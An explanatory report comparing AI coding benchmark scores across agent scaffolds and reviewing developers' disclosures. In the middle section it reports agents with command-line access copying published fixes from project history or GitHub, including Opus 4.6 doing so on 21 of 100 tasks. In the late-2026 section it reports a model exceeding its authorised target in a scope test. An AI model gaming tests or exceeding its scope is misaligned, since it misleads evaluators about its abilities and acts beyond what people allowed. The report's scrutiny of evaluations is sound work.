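If both scores cover about 731 tasks and the runs are independent, the 9.5-point gap has a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 15 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Other differences in the setup are harder to rule out, because a second published score exists for the same pairing. *Auggie tops SWE-Bench Pro* (Joobandi, 2026) reports 49.75% for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code. Joobandi works for Augment Code, which sells the competing agent Auggie. The post also states that Auggie solved 17 more problems than Claude Code, but its percentages imply 15.

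CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety, adds a score in Terminus-2, a scaffold that gives the model only a command line, and quotes Anthropic's own result:

| Scaffold for Opus 4.5 | Source | Score |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | Scale Labs | 45.9% |
| Claude Code | Joobandi | 49.8% |
| Cursor | Joobandi | 50.2% |
| Terminus-2 | CAIS | 51.4% |
| Anthropic's setup | Anthropic, quoted by CAIS | 51.6% |
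| Auggie | Joobandi | 51.8% |
| Claude Code | Quesma | 55.4% |

The two Claude Code scores are almost 6 points apart, and the lower one is only 4 points above SWE-agent's, so we can't conclude that Claude Code adds 9.5 points to Opus 4.5's score. The version, reasoning effort, time limits or something else in the setup may account for much of the gap.

Access to the answers is another possible cause. CAIS found that agents with a command line could copy the published fix from the project's stored history or from GitHub. It hid the history and blocked GitHub before its own runs. Morph cites a user's report that Opus 4.6, in the mini-swe-agent scaffold, exploited the history on 21 of 100 tasks. If the Claude Code run behind the 55.4% had the same access, some of its passes may have come from copied fixes, and a reader would need the run's transcripts to check.

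Readers can still use the 45.9% to compare Opus 4.5 with other models that Scale Labs ran in SWE-agent under the same limits. It isn't directly comparable with the 51.9% that Opus 4.6 scored on the same leaderboard, because Scale ran that model in mini-swe-agent. The CAIS scores, 51.4% for Opus 4.5 and 56.7% for Opus 4.6, are a fairer comparison because CAIS ran both models in Terminus-2. None of these figures is a reliable basis for choosing an agent to work on a company's own code, since Opus 4.5 scored 23.4% on the tasks from private code, according to Morph's copy of Scale's results.

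### What developers disclosed in late 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a dated change log. Six days after publishing the card in September, OpenAI clarified which of its alignment evaluations it had built after training the model, which helps readers judge whether the model might have trained on similar tests. OpenAI also added that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings. In some tests of dual-use knowledge, OpenAI counts refusals as successes to get a cautious upper estimate of what the model can do.

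OpenAI's launch page is less clear about its test conditions. In a test of whether models stay within a task's scope, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time "without production safeguards", and Astra never did. The wording applies the condition only to Sol, so readers can't tell whether Astra also ran without safeguards.

Anthropic's launch pages for its 5.5 models include some reasoning settings and a margin of error. Morph, citing those pages, reports that Sonnet 5.5 scored 70.6% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Opus 5.5 scored 66.4%, though effort settings differ between table rows. The standard error for Opus 5.5 is about 2.6 points. If Sonnet's is similar, the standard error of the difference is about 3.7 points, so the 4.2-point difference is weak evidence that Sonnet is better.

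Anthropic was less specific about possible exclusions when it released Opus 4.7 earlier in the year. It said its screens had flagged some SWE-bench problems as possibly memorised, and that the model's lead over Opus 4.6 held without them. The blogger ddxgz, in *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro Scores*, objected that Anthropic hadn't named the problems or given the score without them. Readers could also have used that second score to compare Opus 4.7 with other companies' models.

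Cognition, a smaller developer, gives the clearest account of human review in *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update*. The company says its staff read hundreds of transcripts and fixed faults such as missing software, graders that ran out of memory and timeouts that differed between scaffolds. For two rival Claude models, it ran three scaffolds and reported the best result, which makes it less likely that a badly chosen scaffold held them back.

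These details are easy to lose when someone else collects the scores. A table by R&D World (2026) lists Claude Opus 4.8 at 82.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and GPT-5.5 at 83.4%, but names a scaffold, Codex CLI, only for GPT-5.5. When the testing company Artificial Analysis ran both models in the same scaffold, Terminus-2, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.6% and GPT-5.5 scored 78.2%, according to Morph. GPT-5.5 led by 0.7 points in the developers' figures and by 3.6 points in the shared scaffold.
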